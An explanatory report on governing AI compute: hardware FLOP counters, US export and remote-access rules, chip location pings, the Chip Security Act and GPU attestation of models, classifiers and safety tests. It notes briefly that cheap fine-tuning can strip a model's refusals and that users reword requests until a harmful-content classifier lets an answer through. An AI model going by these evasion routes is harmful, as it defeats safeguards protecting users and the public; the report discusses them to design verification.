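For the explanation, the interlock computes a hash of the incoming data and records it along with the amount. An auditor signs a statement that they inspected the data with that hash and that humans produced it. Comparing the two hashes is mechanical, but a counter can't determine whether humans made the data, which takes judgment. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could check random samples and trace their sources. If 1 percent of a collection is machine-made, a random sample of 1,000 documents will almost certainly include some of it. The harder part is recognizing those documents and deciding how to classify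 a human novel in machine translation or an article that someone wrote with a chatbot's help.

A delay avoids that judgment, because an auditor or a public blockchain only has to show that the hash existed some time ago. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the hardware halts a run at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must be three months old. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer would need ten runs in a row, and the waiting alone would take more than two years. For runs in parallel, Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough. That is plausible for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results every few seconds, but such a short delay would hardly affect methods that exchange results once an hour.

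Users' questions can't wait three months, so the scheme would let in small amounts of unexplained data and record the total. An allowance of one gigabyte would be far too small for the 140-gigabyte weight file of a 70-billion-weight model, but it would be enough for roughly 250 million tokens of text, all of which another AI model could have written.

### Speed limits in US export rules

Export controls cap how fast a chip can work, so they need no counter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same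 TPP.

The October 2023 rules required a licence to send China any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones. NVIDIA's H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, fell below these limits. The owner of an H20 can't use software to make it as fast as an H100, but can buy more H20s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, about 67,000 H20s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

The H20 also shows that a cap's effect depends on which quantity it limits. When a model generates text one token at a time, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the original H100, so the TPP limit slowed it much more for training than for this kind of inference. BIS (2026) used both TPP and memory bandwidth in a January rule that eased exports to China. The rule moved chips such as NVIDIA's H200 from a presumption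 of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000, their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets other conditions.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). However, BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity through the cloud (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

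A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. Exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in those countries. The total includes linked data centers that operate as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

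Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore slows a large training run for a customer who stays below the limit, but doesn't cap the run's total computation.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The same 1,000 chips may need a licence if a customer uses them to train a language model, but not if the customer uses them to recommend products. Because the chips' TPP is the same in both cases, exporters and data centers have to find out what the customer is doing.

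The November rule also removed a control on exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS had announced the control in January 2025 but never enforced it.

### Limits on connections between chips

Training a large model on many chips requires fast connections between them. Usually, groups of chips process different batches of data, calculate how the weights should change, and average their results before the next step. Limiting the speed of these connections could therefore slow large training runs without reducing each chip's processing speed.

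O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In the Fixed Set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips communicate with each other at full speed, but their connection to anything outside the pod is slow. Under the other design, an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with only a limited number of other authorized chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number. One way to enforce the cap would be to encrypt all traffic between chips and control who gets the keys. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's direct links to other chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power.

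A slow outside connection affects training much more than inference. Suppose a pod can send one gigabit a second. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes of text, so the connection could carry about 60,000 answers a second, and the limit would not affect a chatbot service. But sending one set of changes for a 70-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take about 19 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds and the pods have to exchange results after each one, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

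The limit places little burden on legitimate services, but it lets harmful answers through as easily as harmless ones. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a Fixed Set needs a secure way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might need to tamper with only a few devices to create a bridge between pods. Data could also travel between pods through the servers' ordinary processors, though more slowly.

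Training methods that need less communication are a larger problem. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, the pods in the example would compute for 83 minutes and then exchange data for 19 minutes. The connection that made ordinary training impractical would lengthen this run by less than a quarter.

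O'Gara and colleagues cite the company Prime Intellect, which in 2024 trained a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens using computers on several continents. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10²⁵. It showed that a model can be trained across distant computers, but not that this works as well for the largest models.

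Petrie and Aarne's tally is better suited to this kind of training, because the log travels with the data however slow the connection is. Two pods that exchange results once a day would still receive each other's counts. But every chip would need an interlock. Results from older chips without one would arrive as outside data, and a delay of a few seconds would not matter to pods that exchange results hourly or daily.

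### Capability below the threshold

The amount of computation used to train a model, like the amount used to produce a single answer, does not directly measure the model's behavior. Regulators use training computation as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Several common techniques weaken that correlation.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized set of examples, takes very little computation. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 29 hours on one H100, and adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the total. This can be enough to teach the model a technical specialty or to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests.

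In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. If the teacher's weights come with their log, the teacher's whole count could be added to the student's tally. But the same rule would apply to a model trained on a single paragraph of the teacher's writing, so enforcing it strictly would put many harmless small models over the limit. Counting only the student's own training would leave out the computation that produced much of its skill.

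Using more computation at inference can add capability after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, tend to do better on hard problems when they generate more text before answering. If the 70-billion-weight model generates 100,000 tokens to solve a problem, it uses 200 times as much computation as it does for a 500-token answer, and a count of training computation includes none of it. A meter on the chip would include it, but would show the same total for 200 short answers to 200 people.

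Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a key difficulty for any fixed threshold. It draws on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modeling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That estimate predates reasoning models, so it is only a rough guide to the present rate. If that rate still held, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years.

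Hardware gets cheaper as well. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, it tends to become cheaper to reproduce, and more and more people then have a reason to acquire it. A cap may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but the delay gets shorter unless someone lowers the cap.

### Thresholds as a first filter

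Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute thresholds an indirect proxy but defend them because computation is measurable and a regulator can act before a model is finished. Capability tests come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A threshold also imposes little burden. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so nearly all users of AI chips are far below it and a developer above it can afford some paperwork.

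The threshold in the EU's AI Act was still 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared. The developer of a model above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The computation counted includes the main training run and any fine-tuning or synthetic data generation before release. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. People make both decisions, and the count mainly helps them choose which models to examine first.

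The filter argument gives much weaker support to hardware that halts a run at the limit, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also want. When a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time to a review, but a chip that enforces the same limit prevents the developer from finishing the model. Both methods miss a dangerous model trained with less computation than the limit, though under the EU's approach the Commission can still step in if it learns of the model some other way.

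Proposals also differ on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶, since the computation used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before, which in practice means lowering it.

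These proposals serve different aims. Over two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep covering only the leading models, at the rate Ansari gives, but fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same capability, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. At $2 an hour, a developer could reach the lower threshold for under $2 million, so regulators would have many more models to review.

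## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Export controls restrict where a company may ship an AI chip, but the chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American officials currently look for diversion through trade data, industry tips and occasional visits to foreign data centers. A location check would add evidence from the chip itself.

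GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location, because satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are no better, since a user can route traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne instead recommend measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

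### How a ping limits distance

The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and records the time t between sending the number and receiving the answer.

The message travels both ways and can't go faster than light, so the distance d from the landmark to the chip satisfies

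d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels at only about 200,000 km a second, so if the message went by fiber, there were at most 1,000 km of cable each way.

IAPS gives real network delays for a landmark in Osaka, which can be used to calculate two limits on how far away a chip could be. The limit based on signal speed in fiber is tighter, but someone with a radio or laser link could beat it. Nobody can beat the limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but fewer chips whose owners report their location truthfully would pass a check that uses it.

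| Chip's location | Round trip | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the Tokyo chip can't be there if signals travel at fiber speed. But if regulators use the stricter limit, the speed of light, the circle just reaches Shanghai and the chip's honest owner fails the check. Brass and Aarne expect this to happen often under the stricter limit, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, but every city near a restricted country would need one.

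The result for the Shanghai chip also does not show that the chip is in China. A circle with a radius of 4,848 km includes Japan as well as China, and a chip in Tokyo with a very poor connection could give the same reading. The check failed to clear the chip, which is a reason to investigate.

Any delay in the chip's reply widens the circle in which it could be located. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 100 km to the radius at fiber speed. Internet traffic also takes detours. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip from Seoul takes about 350 milliseconds to either Shanghai or Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away.

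An owner can deliberately delay a chip's replies to pings, but this doesn't help a smuggler who has to show that the chip is close to a landmark in a permitted country. It is more useful against a regulator who estimates a chip's location by comparing delays from several landmarks. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Pings are therefore more secure for ruling out that a chip is in a distant country than for locating it from scratch.

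The signature stops a smuggler from using an ordinary computer next to the Osaka landmark to answer for a chip in Shanghai, because the random number has to travel to wherever the private key is. The timing therefore locates the key, and it locates the chip only if the key has never left it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Those tests do not show how well the method would work across millions of chips, or against an owner who tries to imitate another chip.

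Even a secure ping is imprecise. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). For a signal traveling at fiber speed, a landmark can confirm that a chip is within 80 km only if the answer arrives within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time for the signature. That requires a nearby landmark and a very direct connection. A circle with an 80 km radius covers about 20,000 square kilometers, enough for many data centers. Near a border, this accuracy may not be enough to determine which country the chip is in. Gdańsk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

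### CSET's assessment and the cost of landmarks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only pings and physical inspections met all four of its criteria, which required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

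They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so it is useful that this ranking held across the whole range of assumptions. The ranking doesn't show what share of smuggled chips either method would find in practice.

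CSET recommends a central ping system and inspectors to follow up on its leads. Companies would choose their own methods at first, and BIS could later require one. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent operator would run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that earlier discussion largely neglected significant shortcomings that limit the net value of location checks.

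Chips that do not answer are a clear difficulty for location checks. A smuggler can keep a cluster off the internet, as some legitimate operators do for security. Suppose a register covers five million chips, and 1 percent of the honestly owned ones stop answering during a year because they are broken, in storage or disconnected. Investigators would have to look for the smuggled chips among about 50,000 legitimate ones that had also stopped answering. A thousand chips sold to one buyer that stopped answering in the same week would be a much better lead, but someone would still have to visit the site or question the buyer.

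The landmarks themselves are fairly cheap. Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought a few dozen servers would be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. At those rates, forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

A later IAPS estimate was much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It assumed 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This cost is still small compared with the trade the system would police. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that the chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone were worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Investigators' time may well cost more than the servers, because a person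 has to follow up each lead.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and colleagues from both parties introduced the House version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

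The bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The options include pings, periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, and certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. An operator whose machines are off the internet could therefore comply through audits, but the department could also implement the law without requiring hardware to measure anything new.

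Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Pings have an advantage here because a landmark can send one at any moment.

Rehman also notes that the 2025 bill gave the department 180 days to impose the basic requirement, while the committee's version gives it a year. An assessment of stronger mechanisms was due after one year and is now due after two. The department may then take up to two more years to require them, but the revised bill no longer obliges it to do so. If the law passed in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030, though officials could act sooner.

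The bill also has a clause, as quoted by the CAIS Action Fund in December 2025, that the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause only means that this law does not require a kill switch, though the CAIS Action Fund presents it as a ban. A chipmaker could still build one, and Congress could require one in another law, such as the bill Foster plans on licences to operate chips.

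In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. The Chinese government denounced the plan, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Dalton, a critic of the Act, complained in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that using the defense bill was inhibiting debate about the Act.

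On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members wanted the measures in the final defense bill, but Congress had not yet decided whether to include them.

### Feasibility and NVIDIA's own checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a July 2025 letter, the association and other trade groups had asked for a technical review before any legislation.

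The association's word "infeasible" conflicts with Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA. He said its representatives treated the requirements as plainly achievable but never put this in writing. Public evidence also suggests that location checks are feasible. Developers have demonstrated them on H100 chips with servers rented from Google, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling a software version "technically feasible to develop". The association has a stronger case for "untested", at least for a worldwide system facing smugglers who want to defeat it. However, trade groups also want proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it, and such proof is hard to get without deploying it.

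Commercial concerns are probably as important as technical ones. Transformer reports a worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that without location checks, the United States will have to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, and chipmakers would lose more customers that way. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on what buyers think the software can do besides answer pings.

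In December 2025, NVIDIA announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The company confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that the tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by BIS. NVIDIA announced the requirement two days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls.

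The requirement makes it harder to argue that location checks can't work commercially. But neoclouds have good reason to cooperate because they want to keep buying from NVIDIA, unlike a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and then disappears.

### Permitted chips and forbidden users

A landmark can confirm that a GPU is in Singapore, but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that the chip could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases because the customer's traffic never passes through the landmark. For a customer in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, fiber adds as little as 38 milliseconds to each exchange, too short a delay for a chatbot user to notice. A company can also train a model in Singapore and download the finished weights.

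Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe cloud access as the easiest way around controls on physical chips. If they are right, better location checks could push more buyers from smuggling to renting. That would still give the authorities some leverage, because rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, are supervised by a cloud company that can close a customer's account.

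The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with this by imposing legal duties on people and companies. BIS (2026) described the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP counts computing power for any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered even if all its staff and chips are in Singapore.

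According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Certain American-headquartered buyers are exempt from this requirement.

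To comply, exporters and cloud companies have to find out who owns a customer, whether the customer is renting for another company, and how much computing power it uses across linked sites. Meters can help measure the computing power. To find out the rest, the companies need contracts, ownership records and staff who notice when a small new firm with no obvious business rents a thousand GPUs.

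## Attestation of the software on a GPU

A chip can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, which is called attestation. This shows more than the chip's signed reply to a location ping, which shows only that the chip holds a certain private key. The main users of attestation today are cloud customers, who want to know that a rented machine will keep their data secret from the company that operates it. AI governance researchers hope to use the same reports to show a regulator which model a developer is running and which tests that model has passed.

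NVIDIA's data center GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has not published a full specification, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces the procedure together from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on an H100.

### From a fused key to a signed report

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key, different for each chip, into fuses that only a security processor inside the GPU can read. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
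2. When the GPU starts, code stored permanently on the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. This process is called secure boot, and firmware without a valid signature doesn't run.
3. The GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings. It combines the fused secret with some of these hashes to derive a second key, the attestation key.
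4. A verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU replies with a report of 64 records, which contain the hashes, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads a signed list of the hashes to expect for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. If one differs, the GPU is not in the expected state.

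Secure boot can stop a chip from running unapproved firmware, but a failed attestation has no effect on the machine unless the verifier can withhold something the machine needs. In one of NVIDIA's designs, this is the key to decrypt the AI model, which a separate service releases only after the machine passes attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at startup.

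Attestation compares measured hashes with expected ones and does not assess what the software does. Anyone relying on the result must trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the expected hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. An American cloud customer may find that acceptable, but a Chinese regulator probably would not, given the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip.

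### What the CPU contributes

The GPU's 64 records describe its own firmware and settings. They don't identify the AI model or the program that uses it, because both start out on the server's CPU, the general-purpose processor that sends work to the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore requires a CPU with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide such environments.

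The customer's operating system and programs run inside this area as a "confidential virtual machine". The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never has. It also hashes the software it loads at launch and signs its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together.

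To extend this to a model, the launch software could include a small program that hashes the weight file and refuses to load it unless the result is H. The CPU's report identifies this program by the program's own hash. A verifier who has read the code, compiled it and obtained the hash in the report can conclude that the machine is running model H, provided the code has no back doors, such as a function that downloads and runs new instructions after launch. Without the code, a verifier can use the hash to tell whether the software has changed since last time, but not what it does.

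Traffic between the CPU and GPU is encrypted, but data in an H100's own memory are not, so a firewall has to keep the operator out. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from outside. About 8 percent returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those 1,042 positions matter. The researchers also found that the operator could see some information about the messages between CPU and GPU, though not their contents. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

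Confidential mode slows the machine down somewhat. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the loss on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, but standard software without their adjustments lost 30 to 40 percent. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, and its own tests show throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 percent.

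Training was 10 to 13 percent slower because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. At that rate, the 29-day run in the earlier examples would take three or four days longer. But the measurement comes from a single server, and Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently.

Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work, since precise timings could leak information about protected data. Inspectors who receive a signed report about the software therefore lack some of the measurements that could independently check it.

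### How many GPUs one system can cover

| Generation | Largest protected system | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected area |

NVIDIA left the links unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode to improve performance, though the attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack-sized Rubin system as a single security domain. It says Rubin chips were in full production by June 2026, but its software doesn't yet support every combination. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one of its standard software designs, includes Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but not Rubin. Under that design, all the GPUs in a server must belong to the same confidential virtual machine, so a cloud company can't divide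 them among several customers.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 140 of these racks. Its verifier would have to check each rack's report and confirm that the reports came from the machines that were working together. Otherwise, an operator could forward a report from a compliant machine elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, presented the company's approach to multi-server systems at a conference in June and listed the secure binding of separate components among the problems the industry still has to solve. As of late 2026, attestation of a whole rack is available as a product, but attestation of a large training cluster as one system is still under development.

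### Identity, execution and safety

A developer might use attestation to support three different claims:

- The machine has loaded exactly this file.
- This program ran on this input and gave this result.
- This model is safe.

The claim about the file needs only the steps described so far. The claim about the result also requires the attested program to sign its work. The program creates a new key pair at startup and puts the public key in the CPU's report. After each job, it signs a record containing the hashes of the program, the model, the input and the output. If the hardware is secure and the program has no flaws, nobody can create a valid record for an output that the program did not produce.

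A hash cannot show that a model is safe, so someone has to write a safety test, decide which answers count as failures and choose how many failures to tolerate. The hardware can then show that model H took the test and failed 12 of its 1,000 questions, which is again a claim about a program, an input and a result. The people who wrote the test still have to judge whether 12 failures is acceptable and whether the questions covered the dangers that matter. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

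### A classifier for every reply

Suppose a chat service promises that a harmful-content classifier screens every reply. The classifier is a second trained model that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and the service withholds any reply that scores above 0.5. The code for this is in a gateway program between the chat model and the users. The company publishes the gateway's code and runs it in a confidential virtual machine.

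The user's app checks the attestation report before the conversation starts. It then encrypts the conversation so that only the attested gateway can read the messages or write the replies. Every reply that the app accepts must therefore have come through the gateway, whose code always runs the classifier before sending anything. Without this guarantee, the company could turn the classifier off on busy evenings to save money, and users would have no way to find out.

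Suppose the service produces a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, 50 harmful replies reach users each day and the gateway withholds 9,990 harmless ones. Each of the 50 comes with a valid signed record that the classifier screened it. The record is accurate, because the classifier ran and scored the reply below 0.5.

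A much worse classifier would also pass attestation. If the company switched to one that caught only half of the harmful replies, 500 would get through each day. The app would detect that the hash had changed, but an improved classifier would change the hash too. Even a classifier that scored every reply zero could run in the gateway with a valid attestation report.

The company could also test the classifier in the same protected environment, running it on 1,000 replies that experts had labeled as harmful, and publish a signed record that the classifier caught 950. Outsiders would then know that the company had not invented the score, but they would still depend on the experts' labels and choice of examples. If all the examples were in English, the score would be a poor guide to the classifier's performance in Swahili. Outsiders would also learn little from it about how well the classifier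 works against users who keep rewording a request until an answer gets through.

### Workload certificates

A user can check the replies in one conversation, but a regulator also needs to know whether the company has another server with no classifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers this problem for agreements between states. It describes six layers of verification, ranging from chip features to whistleblower programs. The layer inside the chips relies on secure boot and attestation.

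A workload certificate is a signed record of how a chip produced a result. It might confirm that a developer trained a model with particular code and data, or that a particular model generated a given text. Mithril Security, a French company, released a limited, open-source version in 2023.

In the full proposal, developers first declare whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software verified by secure boot then checks the declaration, because a developer could disguise a forbidden model's weights as other output. The software might examine how data move, since training regularly combines weight changes from many chips in a way that inference does not. Baker and colleagues list reliable detection under deliberate disguise as an open research problem. The signature on the certificate doesn't guarantee that the software has interpreted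 the workload correctly.

The verifier also has to make sure the developer hands over every certificate. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, or the verifier could compare the certificates with the total computing time available. For example, 10,000 chips provide about 7 million chip-hours in 29 days. If the certificates account for only 6 million, the developer has to explain a gap equal to nearly 1,400 chips running for the whole period. Chips could also lose some functions unless the verifier confirms it has received their certificates, which would combine attestation with the operating licences described earlier. A related approach is to keep fuller records for later inspection.

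A cluster could still contain a few chips without the required software, which would exchange data with the others and record nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip require a certificate from any other chip before exchanging data with it. The CPUs need the same check, since a CPU with altered software could send a compliant GPU instructions that nobody logs.

### Tests on secret models with secret questions

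Mutual distrust often complicates safety testing by outsiders. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer those specific ones. O'Gara and colleagues expect hardware to let auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights.

In what Baker and colleagues call a hardware-backed evaluation, the developer and the auditor first inspect and approve a test program. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, and the auditor supplies encrypted questions. Each releases the decryption key only to a machine that attests to running the approved program. The program outputs a short signed result, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

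A short result also protects the weights. A 140-gigabyte model contains about 1.1 trillion bits, and a pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit, so an auditor could not extract the model in any realistic number of tests. The program can also let the auditor put questions to the model without giving the auditor access to individual weights.

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues cite the pilot as an existing use of confidential computing for AI safety evaluations, but they expect that attackers could hack current implementations.

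An attested audit is more useful when the deployed service also attests to its model. If the audit's record and the service's report both contain hash H, a customer can confirm that the model answering questions is the one the auditor tested. Customers currently have to take the company's word for this. Any fine-tuning changes the hash, even if it improves the model, so a developer who updates a model every week needs either a new audit every week or a rule, written by people, about which changes are minor.

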